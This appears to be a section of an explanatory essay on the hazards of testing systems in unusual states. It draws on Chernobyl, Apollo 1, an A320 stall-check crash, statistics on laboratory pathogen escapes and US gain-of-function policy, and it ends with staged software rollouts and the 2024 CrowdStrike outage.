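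The booster broke up on that flight too. According to the FAA statement in Inside Outer Space's *New FAA Statement on SpaceX Starship Flight 9*, this time the debris stayed inside the hazard area, one aircraft diverted and another waited 24 minutes. That is a much better result, but the booster failed over the Gulf on its way back to Texas, so its breakup didn't test the Caribbean part of the zone.

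As launches become more frequent, large zones become harder to justify. The FAA used to let at most 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of hazard areas, a limit meant to give 95% confidence of no fatal accident in 80 years. Head (2026) reports in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* that the agency dropped this limit in June 2026 but kept the most dangerous parts closed. The old figures imply a risk of about one in ten million per crossing. If ten times as many aircraft crossed at that risk, the chance of a fatal accident in 80 years would rise from 5% to about 40%.

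## Tests that put a working system in a dangerous state

Engineers also test systems that have run for years, such as power stations and airliners, and an hour of testing can be far more dangerous than an hour of normal running. The team may switch off protections that would otherwise stop the test, or run the system at a speed or power its operators have rarely seen. Reviewers may check the test plan less closely than routine operation, because the system has a good record and the test is short. The system is also full-sized, so a failure can do as much damage as it would in service.

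A short test can therefore account for a large share of the risk. Suppose a plant runs for 8,000 hours a year and spends one of them in a test state that is 1,000 times as dangerous as normal running. That hour raises the year's risk by about an eighth.

### The question at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a safety feature. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep water flowing through it. If the station lost all outside power, its diesel generators would take a while to start. The designers thought that a turbine, which keeps spinning after its steam supply stops, could power the pumps in the meantime. The test was meant to show that it could do so for 40 to 50 seconds, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's first account, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on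 the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

The 1986 Chernobyl test was the fourth attempt, after the earlier ones had failed (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2016). The IAEA's revised account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, includes a Soviet commission's report, which found that the station should have run the test before Reactor 4 went into service in December 1983. The delay mattered because extra steam would have slowed the reaction in a core with fresh fuel, but by 1986 the core had changed and extra steam sped the reaction up. A test before the reactor went into service would probably have been much safer, though it would have revealed little about the older core.

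### From 3,200 megawatts to 200

At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, and the test was to run at 700 to 1,000. On 25 April the crew lowered the power to about half. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked for a delay, and the reactor stayed at half power for another nine hours. Soon after midnight, while an operator was switching automatic control systems, the power dropped to about 30 megawatts. The crew raised it to 200 and decided to run the test there, at about 6% of full power.

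By then a lot of xenon, a by-product of the reaction, had built up in the core. Xenon absorbs neutrons, which slows the reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled out most of the 211 control rods, which also absorb neutrons. When the test began, the core held the equivalent of about eight inserted rods, though the operating rules required a shutdown if that number fell to 15.

In this type of reactor the cooling water also absorbs neutrons. When some of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and makes more steam. Other effects outweigh this one above about 20% of full power, or 640 megawatts, according to the IAEA's 1986 report, so even the planned test would have come close to that level. Withdrawing the rods strengthened the effect of steam. The power was so low, and the pumps were moving so much water, that the core held almost no steam and the water entering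 it was only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of steam at once.

At 1:23:04 the crew shut off the steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. For about half a minute the instruments showed nothing unexpected. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish, and the control rods began to move down into the reactor core.

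Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When such a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod descended, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push the water out and 18 to go all the way in.

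The alarms for high and rapidly rising power went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. The surge made steam, which raised the power further. In a later calculation that the commission favoured, the power after six and a half seconds was 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on a 20% difference in how the power was distributed at the start. The space around the core could hold the steam from two burst fuel channels, but more than two burst, and the pressure lifted the cover off the reactor. The 1986 report counted 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers, and 135,000 people had to leave their homes.

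### The protections that the crew disabled

The crew had disconnected the emergency cooling system so that it would not start during the test. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the second turbine stopped. According to the IAEA's 1986 report, they blocked the signal so they could repeat the test, and it "would have saved the reactor".

The IAEA's 1992 report withdrew that claim. The signal would have lowered the same rods, so it might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier. The report also judged that the disabled cooling system had made no difference to the accident. The 1986 report had also listed the protection against low water in the steam drums as disabled, but it was still working at a lower setting.

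The crew had not switched off the emergency shutdown, but by raising the rods and lowering the power they had put the reactor in a state where the shutdown increased the reaction instead of stopping it. A list of everything they had switched off would therefore have left out the most important problem.

### How the blame shifted

The 1986 report called the operators' errors and violations the major factors in the accident. It relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna, and they had not mentioned the fault in the rods. Six years later, the IAEA put much more weight on the reactor's design and found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the cooling system, and the normal procedures required the crew to block the turbine signal at such low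 power.

The crew broke the rule on the minimum number of inserted rods, but the staff understood it as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The equipment that calculated the number stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. According to the Soviet commission, the control room never had the figure, which engineers at another power station worked out after the accident. The 1986 report, by contrast, had accused the operator of ignoring a clear warning from the computer.

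Engineers had discovered the rod fault in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Reactor 4 itself. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but he made none. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur. The staged test had revealed the fault while it was still harmless, but the reactor went into service without the promised changes.

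The IAEA still criticized the crew in its 1992 report. When the operators couldn't get back to 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot, which the IAEA judged the most reprehensible of their actions. The Soviet commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but nobody had done the calculations to check. Parts of the technical account are also in dispute. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the idea that the high water flow had caused boiling at the bottom of the core, though he was not a neutral party.

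Both reports criticise the planners for classifying the test as an electrical one that could not affect the reactor. The planners therefore left it to electrical specialists. The IAEA heard in 1986 that the station's safety group had never formally approved the test. The Soviet commission objected that a test which changes the power supply to the main pumps and interferes with protections is a test of the whole reactor. It thought the designers and the regulator should have approved the plan, though no regulation at the time required this.

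### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo spacecraft on its pad in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen under pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire killed all three. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* attributes the fire to an arcing wire, but the official Review Board could say only that the most probable cause was some minor fault in equipment or wiring.

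The Board described the test conditions as "extremely hazardous", according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, but neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised the hazard. Nobody had closely restricted the flammable material in the cabin. The Board also found the arrangements for escape and rescue inadequate, as BTW Media reports. The rehearsal was in one way more dangerous than the flight, because the oxygen had to be at slightly more than atmospheric pressure on the ground to keep air out, while a much lower pressure is enough in orbit.

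NASA had a stricter procedure for dangerous tests. A chart in the files of the Apollo 204 Review Board (1967) shows that the contractor's safety staff first checked each test plan for hazards, and that formal safety approval then applied to the operations classed as hazardous. This early classification therefore determined how closely anyone else would examine the test. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, quotes the Board's finding that the organisations responsible for the Apollo 204 test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". As a result, the launch centre did not take the usual precautions for a hazardous test.

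Five days after the fire, the Apollo manager George Low ordered a review of unmanned tests that used concentrated oxygen under pressure. In a message that Apollo Explorer reproduces, he told staff to make sure that each test was necessary as well as safe.

### An improvised check at 3,000 feet

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, two of the airline's pilots took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft's systems, with five other people aboard. They could not carry out the planned programme among ordinary air traffic, so they cut the flight short.

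One of the remaining checks covered the protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The A320's computers stop the pilots from exceeding the limit on this angle, which is measured by three sensors to protect against a single failure. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that water had entered two of the sensors while workers were preparing the aircraft for repainting. This one cause disabled both sensors, which froze in position at 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight.

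The crew did the check at about 3,000 feet by letting the aircraft slow down. The protection did not work, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had relied on the protection to keep them flying while they tested whether it worked. If they had done the check much higher, they would have had more time to recover.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the final report found that the crew did not know about the ice and lacked training for such flights. Code7700, an aviation site, says the crew had no set test procedure, which encouraged it to improvise. AINonline's *French Accident Investigators Find Hole in EU Regs, Raise Ire of Air New Zealand* (2009) reports that the lease required checks based on Airbus practice, but that European regulations did not cover this kind of flight. The investigators recommended requiring operators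 to at least declare such flights, if not obtain authorisation for them.

| Test | Disabled | Assumed | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Emergency cooling and a shutdown signal, on purpose; the emergency shutdown itself, unknowingly | An electrical test could not affect the reactor | Station management, without formal approval from its safety group |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Nothing switched off, but the crew had no quick way out | A rehearsal on the ground was not hazardous | NASA and its contractor, without the precautions for hazardous tests |
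| XL Airways, 2008 | Stall protection, by ice | The protection would work | Airline and owner agreed on checks in the lease; nobody approved doing this one at 3,000 feet |

### Whether the faults would have surfaced anyway

One defence of these tests is that they only exposed existing faults. For Chernobyl, this defence has good support. The Soviet commission in the IAEA's 1992 report described how an automatic power reduction, without any test or crew mistake, could within about an hour leave the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts with too few control rods inserted. Trying to shut it down might then have caused the same accident. The commission also quoted an analysis according to which such an accident was inevitable.

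The good record of these reactors doesn't refute this. They had run for a little over 100 reactor-years in total without such an explosion. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above about one explosion per reactor every 33 years. With 15 reactors, that still allows an explosion about every two years.

However, start-up tests had already revealed the rod fault in 1983, so the explosion wasn't needed to find it. Each year that no reactor entered the dangerous state gave people another chance to fix the rods. This isn't a strong argument, since nobody had fixed them in more than two years, but the authorities announced the main technical changes within six weeks of the accident.

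The defence is weaker for the A320. Airliners in normal service very rarely fly slowly enough to need stall protection, so the frozen sensors might never have mattered. It was still reasonable to check whether the protection worked, but the pilots did so at a height that gave them little chance to recover when it failed.

The Apollo spacecraft might well have caught fire on the way to orbit or in space. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* points out that a crew in space depends entirely on its craft for safety and that a quick exit would not help. After the fire on the ground, investigators could take the cabin apart. But NASA could have learned about the fire risk by burning the same materials in an empty cabin. Latent faults justify both running such tests and protecting the people near them.

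### Reviewing the test configuration

These cases show the need for a separate hazard review of the state the system will be in during the test. American nuclear rules already required something similar before Chernobyl. Operators had to evaluate in advance any test that their plant's safety report did not describe. *Task CH1*, a list of follow-up work by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that plants carried out thousands of these evaluations every year, but some were inadequate. It also notes that almost all studies of accident risk had looked at reactors running at full power, while the Chernobyl reactor was at low power.

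Reviewers can begin by listing everything that will differ from normal running, including who will be present. They should then ask whether each remaining protection will work in that state, which is harder to answer than whether it is switched on. At Chernobyl, they would have asked what happens if someone shuts the reactor down with nearly all the rods raised. Engineers elsewhere in the Soviet nuclear industry already knew the answer. At Perpignan, they would have asked what keeps the aircraft flying if the protection fails. The review has to cover tests that look harmless too, because the Apollo rehearsal escaped scrutiny by being labelled non-hazardous.

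The plan also needs limits at which the test stops, such as a minimum power or height. If the team cannot keep to the plan, the IAEA advises it to stop while any change is evaluated through a process agreed beforehand. Under that rule, the Chernobyl crew would have had to stop at 200 megawatts. The same rules apply to any test with protections off, including evaluations of AI systems with their safeguards disabled.

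Such a review requires somebody who knows how the system behaves outside its normal range. The people who planned the Chernobyl test did not know, but they could have asked others who did. For a chemical reactor designed by an oracle, there may be nobody to ask, so the chemists would have to learn this from small sealed-cell tests like those that followed the T2 explosion.

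## How often biological containment fails

Using small quantities limits the harm from most chemical tests, but it is much less effective for living microbes, because a few cells or virus particles can multiply if they reach a host. Biologists therefore rely mainly on barriers to contain microbes. They have recorded barrier failures for more than a century, but these records are much more useful for learning how barriers fail than for estimating how often.

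### The four biosafety levels

Laboratories choose among four sets of barriers and practices, called biosafety levels (BSL). Each level adds to the one below it.

| Level | Barriers | Practices | Typical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | An ordinary room with a door and a sink | Staff wash their hands, disinfect surfaces and don't eat at the bench | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
| BSL-2 | Ventilated cabinets for work that could throw up droplets | Only trained staff enter during work, and they wear gloves and eye protection | *Salmonella* |
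| BSL-3 | A separate area behind two sets of doors, with air that flows inwards and leaves through fine filters | Staff open samples only inside cabinets, often wearing respirators | Tuberculosis bacteria |
| BSL-4 | A sealed zone or building with its own air supply | Staff wear full-body suits with piped air, or work through the gloves of gas-tight cabinets, and shower on the way out | Ebola virus |

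To choose a biosafety level, biologists start with the agent's risk group. Health authorities put each known agent in one of four groups, according to how severe its disease is, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The groups range from Group 1, whose agents don't make healthy adults ill, to Group 4, whose agents cause serious or fatal disease, usually have no treatment, and threaten the community as well as the worker. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risk group alone doesn't determine the biosafety level. The laboratory must also assess the procedure, since growing litres of a bacterium is more dangerous than looking at a killed sample under a microscope.

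Most of this knowledge comes from patients, outbreaks and earlier accidents, and a newly designed organism has no such record. Its designers can start from the risk group of the organism they modified, but they presumably modified it to make it behave differently. Animal tests may show how severe the disease is, though TGN1412 showed that their results can be badly misleading. Nobody can ethically test how easily the organism spreads between people. A cautious lab would start at a high containment level and lower it as evidence comes in, so the barriers have to work before anyone knows how dangerous the organism is.

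### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in three cities soon after the 2003 epidemic ended. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes each escape. In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore fell ill after working in a BSL-3 laboratory with West Nile virus samples that, unknown to the student, also contained SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, problems with the air filters and too little training. Officials traced 84 contacts, none of whom caught the disease.

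That December, a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking bag of waste. He was in a hurry to travel, so he disinfected the spill poorly and without the right protective equipment, then flew to a conference in Singapore. At least 74 of his contacts went into quarantine, and again nobody else fell ill.

The Beijing escape was worse, with 11 cases. Two students at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS in February 2004. According to official reports, one of them had failed to kill the virus in a sample, which then contaminated a microscope room. Neither student infected anyone else. In March a third student fell ill, although she did not work with SARS or in a BSL-3 laboratory, and she travelled home by train. Her mother caught the disease and died, and a nurse passed it on to five more people. A researcher at the institute caught it separately. Officials quarantined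 747 people before the outbreak ended.

Both February patients had gone to hospital, but investigators officially identified their infections only in May, through antibody tests. If the institute had stopped work when they fell ill, the third student might never have been exposed to the virus.

The virus left the Beijing laboratory because somebody took out a sample that was supposed to be dead. Similarly, staff at Dugway Proving Ground, an American military site in Utah, shipped live anthrax in 2015 that they believed was dead. A higher biosafety level gives little protection against this error, since people carry the material past the walls and filters on purpose.

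### The drain at Pirbright

Barriers sometimes fail physically. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a cattle farm in Surrey, in southern England, after Britain had been free of it for six years. The virus was a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere. A vaccine company was growing it in 10,000-litre quantities at nearby Pirbright, on a site it shared with a government-backed research institute.

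The company sent its partly treated waste through a pipe to the institute's treatment plant. The pipe was damaged, and virus leaked into the ground. Dhawan and colleagues report that flooding and the tyres of construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud towards the farms. People on the site had long known about the damage, but nobody had repaired it.

The authorities soon thought they had stopped the outbreak. They lifted restrictions on moving livestock, but a second group of farms reported infections in September. Inspectors had missed an infected farm that linked the two groups. The disease reached eight premises, farmers had to cull 1,578 animals, and losses came to about £200 million.

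Investigators could trace this escape because the strain was unusual. A laboratory that leaked a common strain might never find out.

### What the counts include

The most widely cited survey, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), found 94 reports of laboratory infections, covering 309 people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Of those people, 109 were infected in a single *Salmonella* outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues misquote the 309 people as 309 incidents.

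Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to confirmed or suspected procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. One type of *Salmonella* accounts for 150 of the roughly 214 cases in this category, and excluding it lowers the share attributed to procedural errors to about 41%. Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, reviewed 338 infections reported between 2011 and 2020 and found that the route of exposure was unknown in 81% of them. Human error is surely common. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps. But most reports contain too little detail to determine what share of infections it caused.

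Blacksell and colleagues separately list 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of its safety cabinet or out of the laboratory. They attribute ten to procedural errors and one, at Pirbright, to an engineering failure, and give no cause for the other five. The total depends on what is counted as one escape. They count SARS as three escapes, one for each city, while Dhawan and colleagues count six, one for each worker infected in a laboratory.

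*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) states that American laboratories sent the government 639 reports of releases of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most strictly, between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the reports involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approval to work with these agents in 2010. If that number was typical of the seven years, roughly one worker in 6,800 caught an infection each year.

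Canada requires laboratories to report incidents. They reported 928 events between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). In 2022, there were 3.8 exposure incidents per 100 active licences, with two suspected infections (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*). *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience, so better training for beginners would not have prevented all of these incidents.

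### Why the rates are disputed

Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few other countries require laboratories to report accidents. In the rest, researchers depend on what laboratories choose to publish. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) found only 27 reports from the region between 1982 and 2016, 21 of them from rich countries. Fear of stigma probably discourages reporting, and infections without symptoms usually go unnoticed. Even in the older, mostly American surveys, only about 64% of the known infections had been published.

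The totals also depend on how researchers search for cases. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 human cases between 2000 and 2024. Blacksell and colleagues found 309, less than half as many, over a period only about three years shorter.

Nobody knows how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories exist. Garbuglia and colleagues cite 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, but there is no international register to check this figure against. Even for BSL-4 laboratories, which are few and expensive, they found published totals of 43, 69 and 110. The choice among these totals alone can change an estimated accident rate per laboratory by a factor of two and a half.

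Some escapes are never traced to a specific laboratory. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* presents genetic evidence that a widely sold laboratory strain has escaped several times. Its close relatives have been found in rivers and on fruit, vegetables and nuts, and they still infect people. The H1N1 influenza that spread around the world in 1977 closely matched strains from about 1950. Most researchers now accept that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine project, but the facility remains unidentified. The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is unresolved. A World Health Organization advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but it cannot rule out a laboratory incident because it did not receive all the information it requested.

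Published estimates of the yearly rate are scarce. Merler and colleagues cite Klotz and Sylvester, who put the risk of a release at 0.3% per laboratory per year. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell cite a US mathematical model that puts the probability of a laboratory infection at 0.1% to 0.5%, but they doubt whether either figure applies to Asia. The Canadian figures allow a rough check. Forty incidents at a rate of 3.8 per 100 licences imply about 1,050 licences, so nine infections in six years is about 0.14% per licence per year. However, one licence can cover several laboratories, and most of those infections involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*.

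These estimates agree fairly well with each other but not with the number of escapes reported worldwide. At 0.3% a year, 3,515 laboratories would have about ten releases a year. Even if the world had averaged only half that many laboratories since 2000, they would have had more than 100 releases by 2021, but Blacksell and colleagues found 16 escapes from laboratories of every kind. Either most releases go unreported or the rate is too high for a typical laboratory. Both explanations are plausible, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is right.

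### A hundred laboratories for ten years

A low yearly rate can still make an escape likely if there are many laboratories. Suppose each of 100 laboratories has a 0.2% chance of an escape in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of no escape is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

| Escape rate per laboratory per year | At least one escape: 10 laboratories, ten years | At least one escape: 100 laboratories, ten years |
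|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% |

With 100 laboratories, even the lowest estimate makes an escape more likely than not, so the dispute over rates hardly affects the conclusion. The assumption that accidents are independent matters more. Four workers at one Beijing institute caught SARS within a few months. If accidents cluster like this, the same average rate produces more years and laboratories with no escape. The chance of at least one escape is then lower than the table suggests, but an escape is more likely to be one of several.

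An escape in this calculation may also be a single infected worker who recovers at home. The harm depends on what the organism does after it escapes.

### Whether an escaped influenza strain could be stopped

Merler and colleagues tried to estimate this for influenza with a computer model of the Netherlands. The simulated people lived in households and went to schools and workplaces, in line with census data. Each simulation began with one infected worker at a laboratory with 50 to 150 staff. The model had reproduced the 2009 influenza pandemic reasonably well, but nobody could check it against a real escape of this kind.

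The most important variable was the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. Merler and colleagues tried values from 1.1 to 2.5. They assumed that officials would find 60% of the infected people among a patient's family, colleagues and schoolmates, and that three days after the first warning they would close the laboratory, quarantine households and shut 90% of the schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. The model included no vaccines or antiviral drugs. Containment counted as successful if the virus died out within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

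With no response, the escape caused an outbreak about 25% of the time when *R*₀ was 1.1 and more than 80% of the time when it was above 2. Many escapes ended because the first few patients happened to infect nobody. With the full response, the chance of an outbreak was below 10% when *R*₀ was under 1.5. Contained escapes had a median of three infections. Containing a virus like the 1918 influenza, which had an *R*₀ of about 1.8 or higher, would require officials to act within a few days and find well over half of the infected contacts.

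In some simulations, nobody noticed the escape because the worker infected strangers but no colleague or relative whose illness would have pointed to the laboratory. This happened in up to 5% of the runs with an *R*₀ above 1.5, or up to 15% if officials found only 40% of infected contacts. After an unnoticed escape, about half the population caught the virus on average.

The chance of an outbreak also depended on the laboratory's location. For less contagious strains, it was three to five times lower for a laboratory in rural Wales than for one in London.

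The three-day delay seems optimistic given the Beijing outbreak, where the first students fell ill in February and the mass quarantine came in April. SARS was also easier to contain than influenza would be, because it has a longer incubation period and people without symptoms hardly ever spread it. This gives officials time to find contacts before they infect others. With influenza, up to half of transmission may come from people without symptoms.

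Applied to the illustration above, the model's results would give about an 18% chance of at least one outbreak in ten years if all 100 laboratories held a strain with an *R*₀ of 1.5 and the response kept the chance of an outbreak at 10%. With an *R*₀ above 2 and no effective response, the ten-year chance would be 80% or more. These figures greatly overstate today's risk because very few laboratories hold such strains, but they show how much the risk depends on which strains laboratories hold.

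### Whether incidents usually stop with one worker

People who defend this research point out that a typical incident infects one worker and goes no further, and there is good evidence for this. None of the 11 infected Americans passed on the disease, and neither did the workers in Singapore and Taipei. Most of the escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list caused no known infections. They also think laboratory infections have probably become less frequent since the mid-twentieth century, when one survey found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, although they call the comparison crude.

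But the American record is weak evidence about contagious agents. According to Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, six of the 11 workers had brucellosis, four had caught the tularaemia bacterium and one had a fungal infection. These diseases rarely or never pass from person to person, so the workers were very unlikely to infect anyone. Even if the diseases had been contagious, 11 infections with no onward spread would be compatible with a chance of spread as high as 24% per infection. One of the six laboratory workers who caught SARS, which does pass from person to person, started a chain of infections.

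Collections of famous accidents have the opposite bias. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported leaks since 1901, and 80% of them led to cases in the community, presumably because an accident that infects nobody outside the facility rarely becomes known. The true share must lie between 80% and the American figure of zero.

Even if most incidents stop with one worker, a few very large ones can cause most of the harm. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighbourhood. Officials counted 10,528 infections, more than 99% of the human cases in the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list. The bacteria were a weakened strain meant for vaccinating animals, and nobody is reported to have died.

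### American policy since 2025

Governments can reduce the risk by making barriers more reliable or by allowing fewer dangerous experiments. The United States moved towards allowing fewer in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes microbes more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

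A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026, replacing one from 2024 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Federal agencies may not fund work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen (United States Government, 2026). The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. If a listed outcome is merely possible, an independent body must review the project first. Scientists who unexpectedly produce an organism covered by the policy must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years.

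The policy covers any biological agent, while earlier rules relied mainly on lists of known pathogens. This suits newly designed organisms better, because no list can include something that doesn't exist yet. In most cases scientists may still design an organism on a computer, and the rules apply once they propose to make it. But they must then judge whether it is likely to be dangerous, which is hard for an organism with no track record.

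Experts disagree about the policy's likely effects. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes both the ban and the review of borderline cases, arguing that no list could cover everything biologists might do.

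Much depends on guidance that the funding agencies have not yet written. The policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, although *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (Mondaq, 2026) puts the limit at 120. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. The ban still largely excludes privately funded research. Universities that receive federal money must report any such work they host, but the government says it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere.

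## Gradual software rollouts and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

A software company can choose how many machines receive an update first, and it can usually withdraw a faulty update within hours, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has left a laboratory. Software should therefore be one of the easiest things to test in stages. Many companies do this with canary releases, named after the caged birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. The company sends a change to a small share of machines and extends it to the rest only if those machines keep working normally.

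### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of advice for engineers who run large services, describes how to release software gradually. Engineers install the new version on a few per cent of the machines and leave the old version on the others, which act as a control group. Both groups handle ordinary traffic while the engineers compare crashes, failed requests and response times. If the new version does about as well as the old one after a set time, they install it on more machines, often in several stages. If it does much worse, they restore the old version. Software can do this automatically when the gap between the groups passes a limit.

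Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. Exposing a smaller share of traffic reduces the damage proportionally, but it also makes the fault harder to notice, because a 1% error rate across the whole service may look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to measure the old and new versions separately. Comparing the same machines before and after the change is less reliable, because people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

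The length of a canary stage depends partly on how often the company releases software. Google advises running one canary at a time, so a company that makes 20 releases a day has at most 72 minutes for each. If the limits for failing a canary are too strict, engineers get so many false alarms that they start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

Shadow running and feature flags also limit exposure. In shadow running, engineers send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers, so users never see its mistakes. A feature flag lets engineers install new code switched off, then turn it on for one group of users at a time.

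### The missing input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

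CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February. The feature looks for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Its definition listed 21 inputs, or pieces of data about each event, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike sends detection rules separately, in small files, and each rule gives a pattern to match against the inputs. Until July, every rule had a wildcard for the 21st input, which matches any value, so Falcon never had to read that input.

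One of the two rules CrowdStrike sent on 19 July checked the 21st input for a specific pattern. The next time Windows reported an event of this kind, Falcon tried to read that input, which did not exist, and so read past the end of the list in memory. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this crashes the whole machine.

Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 of the company's automated test cases used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input, as did the rule in a March stress test. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared the new rules with the feature's definition. The definition wrongly listed 21 inputs, so the validator accepted a rule that used all 21.

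Four earlier rules had run on customers' machines since the spring without trouble, and CrowdStrike cites this record as one reason it released the new ones. But none of the four used the 21st input, so they did not test for this fault, no matter how many machines ran them.

### Staged programs and unstaged rules

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, but not its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that new versions went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. They had no similar control over the detection rules, so customers running an older version still received the faulty file if that version dated from late February or later.

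An update that contains only configuration data is not much safer than one that contains code, because data can determine which parts of a program run. CrowdStrike stresses that the rules are configuration data and not code, but the new rules made Falcon use faulty code that had been on customers' machines for almost five months.

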